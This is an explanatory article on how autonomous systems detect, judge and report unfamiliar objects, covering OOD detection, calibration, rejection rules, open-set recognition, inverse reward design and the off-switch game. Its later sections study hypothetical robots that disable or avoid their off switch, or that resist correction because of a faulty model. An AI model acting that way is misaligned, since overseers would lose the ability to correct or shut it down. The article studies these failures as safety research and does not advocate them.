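# How autonomous systems recognise and report objects and situations absent from their training or records

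## What it means for something to be absent from training or from records

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act largely without human supervision, such as household robots, driverless cars, delivery drones and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Most now rely on machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to a large set of examples, the training data, instead of writing a rule for every case. No training data covers everything, so a driverless car will sooner or later meet a vehicle, an animal or a piece of debris that none of its training images showed. Many systems also carry records of what exists, such as a road map, an inventory or a table of satellite orbits, and these have gaps too.

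Absence from training and absence from records are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A thing is absent from training when the model's training examples included nothing like it. It is absent from records when it is not in any catalogue, meaning a list of known things that a system checks sightings against.

| | In a catalogue | In no catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar from training** | A traffic light that stands on the car's map | An ordinary parked car, missing from the map |
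| **Unfamiliar** | A rare satellite with a published orbit, shown to an image classifier trained on common ones | A home-made trailer lying across the lane |

An image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, cannot identify the rare satellite, but a look-up by position identifies it at once. The look-up fails for the parked car, which the classifier can recognise.

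Whether something counts as absent depends on what it is compared against. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions engineers designed the vehicle for. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the model may not learn it if only a few training images contain it. Similarly, an object can be missing from one catalogue and listed in another. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, the clearing house for asteroid observations, announced a near-Earth asteroid named 2018 CN41 and deleted it less than 17 hours later. The object was the Tesla car that SpaceX had launched towards the orbit of Mars in 2018, according to Astronomy's *Astronomers just deleted an asteroid*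 (2025). A NASA orbit database listed the car, but the Center's automatic check used a different list and found no match.

### Four tasks

Coping with an unknown thing involves noticing that it is unfamiliar or unrecorded, judging whether it matters, reporting it, and responding. Earlier research separates some of these steps. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, treat detecting unfamiliar conditions and responding to them as separate problems. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) separates describing a new thing from acting on the description, and gives a hotel robot that cannot describe what it sees two default actions, doing nothing or telling the staff. Judging is a separate step here because much that is new is harmless, and an agent should be able to notice a harmless change and ignore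 it. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) raises the question of whether a noticeable change that doesn't affect an agent's performance is a novelty at all.

Suppose a robot clears a kitchen table every evening, and one day there is a nebuliser, a small machine that turns liquid medicine into mist, among the plates. None of the robot's training images contained one. The robot labels it a kettle, with 94% confidence, and puts it on the hob. Its makers install a better detector, and the robot now registers the nebuliser as unfamiliar, but a rule treats every unfamiliar object under two kilograms as clutter, so the robot puts it in the bin. The makers change the rule so that anything with a power cord counts as possibly important, and the robot writes "object 4417, low confidence" to a log that nobody reads. They then have the robot send the message to the owner's phone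 instead, with a photograph. This report is good, but the robot keeps clearing the table while it waits and puts the nebuliser in the dishwasher before the owner replies.

Fixing one failure exposes the next, so a high detection rate alone is weak evidence that a system is safe. Accidents also need to be analysed one failure at a time. For example, the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had detected her seconds before the impact.

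### Semantic and covariate shift

The technical terms for absence from training come from statistics, which treats data as samples from a source, or distribution. An input is in-distribution if it could plausibly have come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. This doesn't specify how different the source has to be, and Sinha and colleagues note that the field has no agreed precise definition.

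An input can differ from the training data in two main ways. In semantic shift, the input shows a kind of object for which the system has no class. In covariate shift, familiar things look different because of fog, a new camera or a new city. If x is the input and y its correct label, covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y given x), while semantic shift adds values of y that were absent from training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. A car trained without bicycles encounters semantic shift when a bicycle appears, and a car trained only by day encounters covariate shift after dark. A car trained only by day and without bicycles encounters both when a bicycle appears at night.

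Which of these a detector should flag depends on its job. Most detectors target semantic shift, according to Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, because engineers want a model to cope with changed appearances, but it cannot name a class it was not trained on. They make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model may have to refuse anything that departs from its training data. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, a survey of detectors for networks of linked data, that a known class from a new domain is in-distribution for a detector of new classes but OOD for a detector of new domains. Readers therefore need to know which kind of shift the testers targeted to interpret a published detection rate.

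### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's prediction may be uncertain because the input is random or ambiguous, as when a blurred shape could be a cup or a bowl. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates both with a weather forecaster, who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate itself is unreliable. An unfamiliar object should raise epistemic uncertainty.

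The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the classification depends on the model of the situation. A coin toss looks purely aleatoric, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Whether more data reduces uncertainty also depends on where the data come from, as Young (2026) shows with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Inputs are either 0 or 1, and a fair coin toss fixes a hidden bit in advance. Every label at 0 is a fresh coin toss, while every label at 1 equals the hidden bit. If all the training data come from 0, more samples from 0 carry no information about the label at 1, so the uncertainty about that label stays at one full bit. A single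 observation at 1 removes it. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, because anyone who knew the hidden bit could predict the label with certainty.

The kitchen robot is in a very similar position. It will not learn what a nebuliser is from more photographs of the same kitchens, but it might from one labelled photograph of a nebuliser. Young also covers the case in between, where a small fraction of the training data comes from the missing region. If that fraction is one in 100,000, another 10,000 samples make almost no difference.

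Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the models that still fit the data, and others define it by how many such models remain. If only two remain, and one predicts yes with certainty while the other predicts no with certainty, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under the first definition and close to its minimum under the second. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites such conflicts to argue that the strict division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down even in simple cases. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) points to three earlier studies in which aleatoric measures identified OOD inputs better than epistemic measures did, although the definitions imply the opposite. The two terms remain useful for describing why a system is unsure, but a number labelled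 "epistemic" is weaker evidence that an object is new than the definitions suggest.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Of all predictions that a calibrated model makes with 70% confidence, 30% should be wrong, as *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) puts it. To check this, a tester groups predictions by stated confidence and counts. Suppose the kitchen robot has named 400 objects:

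| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 80% | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| 95% | 200 | 164 | 82% |

The robot is calibrated at 60% confidence and overconfident above that. Over all 400 objects, its average confidence is 82.5% and its accuracy is 74%. Real networks can be overconfident too. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that average confidence closely matched accuracy in LeNet, an early image network, but was well above accuracy in the more modern ResNet. For a robot, the relevant confidence is often its estimated chance of completing a task. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) also found miscalibration in this kind of confidence, in models that turn camera images and written instructions into motor commands.

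A program that gives each of ten equally common digits a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it can't tell them apart. Calibration on familiar inputs also does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% when given random noise.

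### Scores, thresholds and how to grade a detector

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. If higher scores mean less familiar inputs, it flags those above the threshold and accepts the rest. When a detector is meant to find new kinds of object on a kitchen table, a mug in dim light still counts as familiar if the training data included mugs.

| Object | Truth | Score |
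|---|---|---|
| Mug | familiar | 0.10 |
| Plate | familiar | 0.15 |
| Salt lamp | unfamiliar | 0.20 |
| Fork | familiar | 0.25 |
| Kettle | familiar | 0.40 |
| Ear thermometer | unfamiliar | 0.40 |
| Drone battery | unfamiliar | 0.60 |
| Mug in dim light | familiar | 0.70 |
| Insulin pen | unfamiliar | 0.80 |
| Nebuliser | unfamiliar | 0.90 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking quality without a threshold. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with a tie counting as half. Five unfamiliar and five familiar objects make 25 pairs. The salt lamp outscores two familiar objects. The thermometer outscores three and ties with the kettle, which counts as 3.5. The battery outscores four, and the insulin pen and the nebuliser each outscore all five. The total is 19.5 out of 25, so the AUROC is 0.78.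 Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

A working robot also needs a threshold. If its makers want it to accept 80% of familiar objects, they can set the threshold at 0.40, and the robot will accept four of the five. It will also accept the salt lamp and the thermometer, which makes the false-acceptance rate two in five, or 40%. At a threshold of 0.25, the lamp would be the only unfamiliar object accepted, but the robot would query two of the five familiar objects.

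FPR95 is the same calculation with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Five familiar objects are too few for it, since each is worth 20 percentage points. With 1,000, the tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 950, then reports the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts, with a lower share being better. FPR stands for "false positive rate". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and many later papers count familiar inputs as the positives, so an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts is a false positive. Other papers fix the detection of unfamiliar inputs at 95% and report how many familiar ones the detector rejects. *GOLD* (2025), a paper on a detector for graph data, describes the measure both ways in one paragraph, so readers need to check how each figure was calculated before comparing results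 from different papers.

A detector can have an AUROC better than guessing and still be nearly useless. In one of the tests by Cai and colleagues, on synthetic networks with unseen classes, a detector called GPN had an AUROC of 61.1% but accepted 91.6% of unfamiliar items when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the usual measures for taking too little account of the threshold, which a deployed system has to use. The problem is worse when unfamiliar objects are rare. If ten objects in 10,000 are unfamiliar, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar ones raises about 500 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

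Object detection software scores only the regions it has picked out, and *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that AUROC and FPR95 therefore cannot register an unknown object that the software ignored. If the robot's camera software overlooks the salt lamp, the lamp drops out of the table and the AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.875.

### Provenance

All of these measures concern absence from training. Something absent from records may look ordinary, but the system has no account of its provenance, meaning where it came from, who has held it and how it has changed. *PROV-DM* (2013), a provenance standard from the web standards body W3C, gives the example of a car designed in Japan, manufactured in Korea, shipped to Boston, sold, driven to Cambridge and serviced there. A second-hand buyer would want that history but could not learn most of it by looking at the car. Lineage is the part of provenance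 that covers what was derived from what, and in which order. It matters most for datasets and AI models, since people make new ones from old ones.

A system that finds something unrecorded needs to know its history, because the right response often depends on it. The supposed asteroid of 2025 appeared as a moving point of light, and its orbit was well measured but not enough to identify it. The amateur astronomer who had submitted it grew suspicious because its path resembled a spacecraft's route to Mars. He searched a NASA database for a matching mission, found none, and asked on a mailing list, where the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell connected the object with the 2018 launch. McDowell told Astronomy that, in the worst case, such a mix-up could lead a space agency to spend a billion on a probe to an asteroid and learn on arrival that it isn't one. When nobody remembers where an object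 came from, investigators have to reconstruct its history from traces in the object itself.

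## Rejection rules, novelty detection and open-set recognition, 1957 to 2015

The classic rule for declining to answer comes from machines that read cheques. In the 1950s these machines converted each magnetic-ink character into an electrical signal and compared it with the signals of the characters they could recognise. Poor printing and electrical noise made some signals ambiguous, and misreading a digit did more harm than having a clerk check it. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 when the machine should abstain, and in 1970 how many errors each abstention prevents. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, an anthology of early work on classification.

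### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error costs c_e, a rejection costs c_r and a correct answer costs nothing. Let m be the probability of the likeliest class, given the input. If the machine names that class, it is wrong with probability 1 − m, so the expected cost is c_e(1 − m). A rejection costs c_r whatever the truth is. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

c_r < c_e(1 − m), which is the same as m < 1 − c_r/c_e.

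If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. A signal that is 90% likely to be a 4 has an expected loss of 0.1 if read as a 4, so the machine should read it that way. If the signal is 55% likely to be a 4 and 45% likely to be a 9, guessing 4 has an expected loss of 0.45, and the machine should pass the cheque to a clerk.

To decide whether to reject an input, the machine only needs to determine which side of the threshold the probability is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this fact to train classifiers that decide when to reject without estimating probabilities. The cost of a rejection can also differ from input to input, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, a household robot might assign a higher cost to asking its owner a question at three in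 the morning.

As the threshold rises, each additional rejection prevents fewer errors on average. Characters with a top probability of 0.8 would have been read correctly 80% of the time, so rejecting 100 more of them prevents 20 errors and discards 80 correct readings. At 0.95, another 100 rejections prevent only five errors. Chow used this relation to calculate the error rate from rejections alone, without looking up the right answers. A tester raises the threshold in small steps from its current value to 1, multiplies the share of characters newly rejected at each step by their chance of error, and adds up the results.

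*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only if the estimated probabilities are correct, and proposes a separate threshold for each class to handle estimates that contain errors. Real classifiers are often overconfident, so in practice Chow's rule is at best a good approximation.

### Inputs from no known class

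Chow's rule catches a smudge that could be a 4 or a 9, but it can miss a character from another alphabet. The reason is the way Bayes' rule produces the probabilities:

P(class k given x) = p_k F(x given k) / [p_1 F(x given 1) + … + p_n F(x given n)]

Here p_k is the share of inputs that belong to class k, and F(x given k) is the density of that class at x, which is high where its members are common. The division makes the probabilities sum to one, but it also removes information about how rare the input is overall. If x looks like neither a mug nor a bowl, its density might be 10⁻¹² for mugs and 10⁻¹⁵ for bowls. When the two classes are equally common, the formula still gives a 99.9% probability that x is a mug.

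Suppose the kitchen robot tells mugs from bowls by width alone. Mugs average 8 cm wide and bowls 16 cm, and both widths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Mugs and bowls are equally common. Chow solved the general form of this problem. Under his formula, with a threshold of 0.8, the robot rejects only objects between 11.3 and 12.7 cm wide. The table compares this with a rule that rejects any object whose width has an overall probability density below 0.0001 per centimetre.

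| Object | Width | Top probability | Overall density | Chow's rule | Density rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mug | 8 cm | 99.97% (mug) | 0.10 | accepts | accepts |
| Very wide mug | 12 cm | 50% (mug or bowl) | 0.027 | rejects | accepts |
| Small drone | 28 cm | over 99.99% (bowl) | 0.0000000015 | accepts | rejects |

The drone is six standard deviations wider than the average bowl, yet Chow's rule accepts it as a bowl with near certainty. If the drone had to be either a mug or a bowl, "bowl" would be the best guess. The proof that the rule is optimal assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes. Before starting the analysis, Chow also removes any region where those classes have zero density, and unfamiliar inputs may well fall there.

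A rejector that uses densities can still have the blind spot. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) describes a rejector that thresholds a ratio of two densities, and proves that it can reproduce Chow's rule exactly, in which case it would also accept the drone.

### Modelling the training data

In the 1990s researchers began to model the training data so that a system could estimate how unusual an input was before relying on a classifier's answer. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop described novel inputs as an important source of errors in neural networks and studied how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the output. He measured novelty by the density of the training data at the input, and counted the input as novel if the density fell below a threshold. He had tested the approach on an oil-monitoring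 application in a 1993 conference version of the paper.

A common way to estimate the density is to place a small bump, usually a normal curve, on every training example and average their heights at the new input. Bayes' rule then gives the threshold if unfamiliar inputs are treated as one more class. Suppose a fraction q of all inputs are unfamiliar, spread evenly with density u, and the familiar ones have density p(x). An input is more likely to be unfamiliar than familiar when (1 − q)p(x) < qu. If 1% of the objects on the kitchen table are unfamiliar and their widths are spread evenly between 0 and 100 cm, u is 0.01 and the threshold is about 0.0001, as in the table. But q and u are guesses, because the makers have no data on objects they have not thought of.

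In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) tried to reduce the number of thresholds that engineers had to choose by hand. They modelled normal data as a mixture of Gaussian distributions that grew during training, then reused the threshold that governed its growth to decide which inputs were novel. They applied the method to find epileptic seizures in a recording of medical signals.

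Density estimates need far more data as the number of measurements grows. If each measurement is divided into ten ranges, one measurement gives ten cells to fill with examples, and six give a million. But a detector needs only the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so Schölkopf and colleagues (2001) developed the one-class support vector machine, which estimates that boundary without first estimating the density.

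Their method uses a function Φ to map each of the m training examples to a point in a space of many dimensions. It then looks for a plane, with direction w and offset ρ, that has most of the points on one side and the origin on the other:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/νm)(ξ₁ + … + ξₘ) − ρ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i.

The machine accepts a new input x if w·Φ(x) ≥ ρ. Each ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short of the plane, so the sum penalises leaving training examples outside. The other two terms push the plane away from the origin, which tightens the boundary. The origin can stand for everything unfamiliar because Φ is usually the feature map of a Gaussian kernel. w·Φ(x) is then a weighted sum of terms that shrink towards zero as x moves away from the training examples, so an input far from all of them scores almost zero and falls on the origin's side of the plane.

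The parameter ν, which lies between 0 and 1, limits the share of training examples outside the boundary. Lowering ρ by a small amount δ raises the term −ρ by δ and reduces the penalty for each example outside the boundary by δ/νm. If more than νm examples were outside, this change would lower the objective, so the solution could not have been optimal. With m = 1,000 training images and ν = 0.05, at most 50 can be outside. The reverse argument shows that at least 50 are on the boundary or outside it. An engineer can therefore use ν to limit false alarms on the training data, but ν does not indicate how many unfamiliar inputs the machine will detect.

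The results also depend heavily on the choice of kernel and its settings. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, the boundary can fit so tightly around the training examples that the machine rejects new examples of the same class. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues consider such failures to generalise one of the main reasons the method never became popular in computer vision.

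### Open-set recognition

A one-class machine separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs but does not classify the familiar ones. Many systems have to do both. In open-set recognition, a system should assign each input to a known class, or label it unknown if it belongs to none of them. Face recognition researchers had already tested systems with photographs of people who were not on the system's list of known people, but Scheirer and colleagues knew of no earlier formal definition of the problem.

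They started from the shape of the region that a classifier assigns to a class. An ordinary support vector machine separates dogs from frogs and birds with a plane, and every input on the dog side becomes a dog, however far it is from any training image. In their illustration, a raccoon ends up there. Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from all training data open space. The open-space risk of a class is the share of its region that lies there:

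open-space risk = volume of open space labelled as the class / total volume labelled as the class.

For a plane, the risk is close to its maximum of 1. Suppose the training data fit in a ball of radius 1, and the possible inputs fill a ball of radius 10. With d measurements per input, the risk is about 1 − (1/10)^d, or 0.99 for two measurements and 0.999 for three.

A classifier could keep open-space risk low by accepting almost nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of that risk and training error. Their classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only inputs between the two. The gap between the planes makes up a smaller and smaller share of the ball as the ball grows, approaching zero, so the open-space risk is small. However, the gap extends without limit parallel to the planes, so some inputs far from all training data still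 fall inside it. The 1-vs-set machine did better than ordinary and one-class support vector machines in their tests on object recognition and face matching.

The paper also proposes a measure of how open a test is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)),

where the target classes are those the system has to identify. With ten training classes, the same ten as targets and the same ten in the test, openness is 0%. If the testers add 40 unknown classes, it is 1 − √(20/60), or 42%. With 990 unknown classes it is 86%. The measure counts classes but ignores how similar they are. Forty unknown types of cup and forty unknown types of lorry would make a test of kitchen objects equally open, though the lorries are much easier to reject. Testers also have to choose the unknown classes, usually by withholding some from training, so a good result may not carry over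 to objects that nobody thought of including.

### Open-world recognition

A kitchen robot that labels the nebuliser unknown every evening for a year is safe but not very useful. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) extended open-set recognition by requiring the system to learn from what it rejects. It detects and collects unknown inputs, people label them, and the system adds the new classes without retraining from scratch.

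Bendale and Boult's algorithm, Nearest Non-Outlier, builds on a classifier that stores the average of each class and assigns an input to the class with the nearest average. That classifier usually converts distances into probabilities that sum to one. If an input is far from all the averages, the nearest class then has a probability near 1, the same failure as with Chow's rule. Nearest Non-Outlier drops this normalisation. It gives each class a score proportional to 1 − d/τ, where d is the input's distance from the class average and τ is the cut-off distance at which the score reaches zero. If an input is beyond the cut-off for every class, the algorithm labels it unknown. To add a class, it only has to average the newly labelled examples.

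Bendale and Boult tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, treating 500 categories as known and 500 as unknown. In one experiment they used 200 categories to learn how to measure distance, which took 22 hours, and then added 100 at a time until the system had 500. Their algorithm was about as accurate as the simple classifier when the test had no unknown images, and almost 74% more accurate when it included all 500 unknown categories. Part of this gain was inevitable, because the simple classifier cannot answer "unknown" and so gets every unknown image wrong.

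The test left out much of the difficulty of learning in the open world. Bendale and Boult assumed that human labels were perfect, and they took the images for each new class from the dataset instead of from the system's own rejections. They expect errors to compound if a system learns from its own test results. They also prove that some threshold always reduces the open-space risk to zero, but concede that at this threshold the system may recognise little or nothing beyond its training examples.

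### Distances between images

Density thresholds, Gaussian kernels and class averages all treat inputs that are close together as similar. This works for the width of a mug, but distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. If a photograph shows a cloth with black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting the camera's view by one pixel swaps every black and white pixel. By the usual measure of distance, the new photograph is twice as far from the original as a plain mid-grey square is. An open-space method that works on pixels could therefore accept the grey square and reject the shifted photograph of the cloth.

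Bendale and Boult described each image by counts of 1,000 types of local pattern instead of its pixels, and learned from labelled examples how to weight those counts. But a description that separates mugs from kettles may still leave out whatever distinguishes a nebuliser from a kettle, and then no threshold can separate the two. A small open-space risk in the simplified description can also correspond to a much larger one in the original data, which may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions left out. Bendale (2016) instead used features that a neural network had learned. The method, OpenMax, estimates the probability of an unknown class from activity in the network's second-to-last layer. Modelling the density of images directly would avoid choosing features, but later density models failed on images for other reasons.

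## Agents that recognise unfamiliar situations and act with caution, from 2008

Rejection rules and open-set classifiers label an input or flag it as unfamiliar. An agent also has to choose actions, and these affect what it observes next, so guarantees that assume a fixed source of inputs don't apply to it. A robot that never opens a cupboard, for example, collects no data about its contents.

### Learning that knows what it knows

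Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed a framework that avoids this assumption. For every input, the learner must either give an answer within a set distance ε of the truth or say "I don't know". In the second case, it then observes the outcome. The chance that it ever gives an inaccurate answer must stay below a small number δ. The number of times it says "I don't know" must also stay within a fixed limit, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. According to *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017), if the learner saw the right answer in every round, the framework would be the special case of abstention with penalties in which the penalty for an error is infinite. Under Chow's rule, an infinite penalty for errors raises the threshold to 1, so the machine answers only when it is certain.

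One of the paper's examples is a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two are. With three patrons A, B and C, there are six possible pairs, such as AB, where A starts fights and B prevents them. The learner keeps every pair that fits what it has observed and answers only when all the remaining pairs give the same prediction.

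| Present | Pairs predicting a fight | Pairs predicting no fight | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AB, AC | BA, BC, CA, CB | don't know | no fight |
| A, B, C | none | BA, BC, CA, CB | no fight | no fight |
| A, B | BC | BA, CA, CB | don't know | fight |
| B | BC | none | fight | fight |

The learner said "I don't know" twice. It can say this at most five times, because each time it eliminates at least one of the six pairs, and the true pair always remains. On the second night it answered correctly with four pairs still possible. With ten patrons the limit is 89, whereas a learner that memorised the outcome for every possible group might say it 1,024 times.

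Other problems require many more "I don't know" answers. Suppose a machine runs only if every switch in a certain subset of its 40 is on. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "won't run" whenever it is unsure, and it will be wrong at most 41 times. If mistakes are forbidden, it may have to say "I don't know" about a million times, since the number of such answers grows at least in proportion to 2^(n/2) for n switches.

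The guarantee also requires one of the learner's hypotheses to be true. If the bar has two troublemakers, all six pairs are wrong, and the learner may make confident false predictions before it has eliminated them all. This case matters most for objects nobody thought of, and Li and colleagues left it as an open problem.

They designed the framework for exploration, in which an agent tries things because it does not know their outcome. In their navigation example, the cost of a path segment is a weighted sum of three known features, whose weights the agent must learn. Once it has found that a segment with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1, it can deduce that [0, 1, 1] costs 2. It cannot deduce the cost of [0, 0, 1], so it assumes that the segment costs nothing, tries it, and finds the lowest-cost route. This assumption is reasonable when the worst outcome is a longer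 route, but not when the unknown segment might destroy the robot.

### Inverse reward design

Designers often tell an agent what to do through a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, but they write it with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. They propose that the robot treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one, and interpret it in light of the environment she designed it for.

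Let w be a list of weights, one per terrain, that describes a possible intended reward. Let φ be the average amount of each terrain that the robot crosses in the training environment when it follows the stated reward. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to state a reward if it leads to behaviour that she values:

P(stated reward given w) ∝ exp(β w·φ)

A higher β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives

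P(w given stated reward) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ) / Z(w),

where Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards she could have stated, each with its own φ. The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero for every one of them. The lava weight therefore has no effect on either the exponential or Z(w), and the stated reward tells the robot nothing about the value of lava.

A robot that accounts for its uncertainty about lava can still drive through it. Suppose each dirt cell scores −1, and the robot treats lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 as equally plausible. A direct route over four dirt cells and one lava cell scores −4 on average, and a detour over eight dirt cells scores −8, so a robot that maximises the average score drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot plan for the worst plausible weights instead. The direct route then scores −14, and the robot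 takes the detour.

They tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava and compared it with the share for a robot that took the stated reward literally. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, the method reliably avoided lava. It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings over lava, one indicating grass and the other the target.

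In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator and saw only 50 raw measurements per cell. The designer fitted her reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The results were similar. But when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, both robots did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Cautious planning can't fully make up for a classifier that has no "unknown" label.

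The drawback of worst-case planning is that it avoids everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple model to study whether a robot that asks a person before acting has reason to accept the answer. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to permit the action or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's objective is to maximise the person's utility, but it is uncertain about U.

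Suppose the kitchen robot is deciding whether to put the nebuliser in the dishwasher. It estimates a 90% chance that this is worth +10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −50.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Wait for a person who always decides correctly | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

Waiting is better by 5, because the person blocks the action only when it is harmful. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

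If the person decides wrongly with probability e, however, waiting is worth 9 − 14e, so the robot should wait only if e is below about 36%. If the robot becomes 99% confident that the action is good, the limit falls to about 5%. A low limit can be appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident also has little reason to defer to a person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

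In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers cannot solve this problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn only from the person's decision. With other sources of information, the robot might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

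### When the agent's model is wrong

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that these results assume the robot reasons from a correct model. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to satisfy human preferences it has to infer.

In Carey's example, one action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and the alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. This robot prefers the action whether it values it at 2 or 54, so nothing the person says can change its choice. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because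 the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

Carey considers several replies:

- **Hard-code obedience to the switch.** The person can then secure an average value of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, it will do so.
- **Compensate the robot for being switched off**, so that it has no preference either way. This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot something, but fails if avoidance brings even a slight benefit, for example because it can reuse the switch's parts.
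- **Let the robot follow orders at first** and act independently only if its model predicts them accurately. A robot that cannot distinguish two actions can pass this test. If it treats "shut down" and "carry on" as the same action, it will predict every order perfectly and then always carry on.

He proposes combining a small shutdown module, which engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system, with a robot that has a slight incentive to keep the module. He describes what such a module should do but doesn't build one. *Human Control* (2023) accepts the objection and notes that an inaccurate prior makes instructions less effective for correcting important errors.

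A robot can also stay unsure of a person's goal because two goals lead to the same behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this an inference ceiling. Suppose fetching a cup is the only sensible action for someone who wants tea, and one of two equally good actions for someone who wants to tidy up. If a robot considers both goals equally likely and then sees the person fetch a cup, the probability it assigns to tea rises only to two thirds, even if the person is perfectly rational.

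### Pessimistic agents

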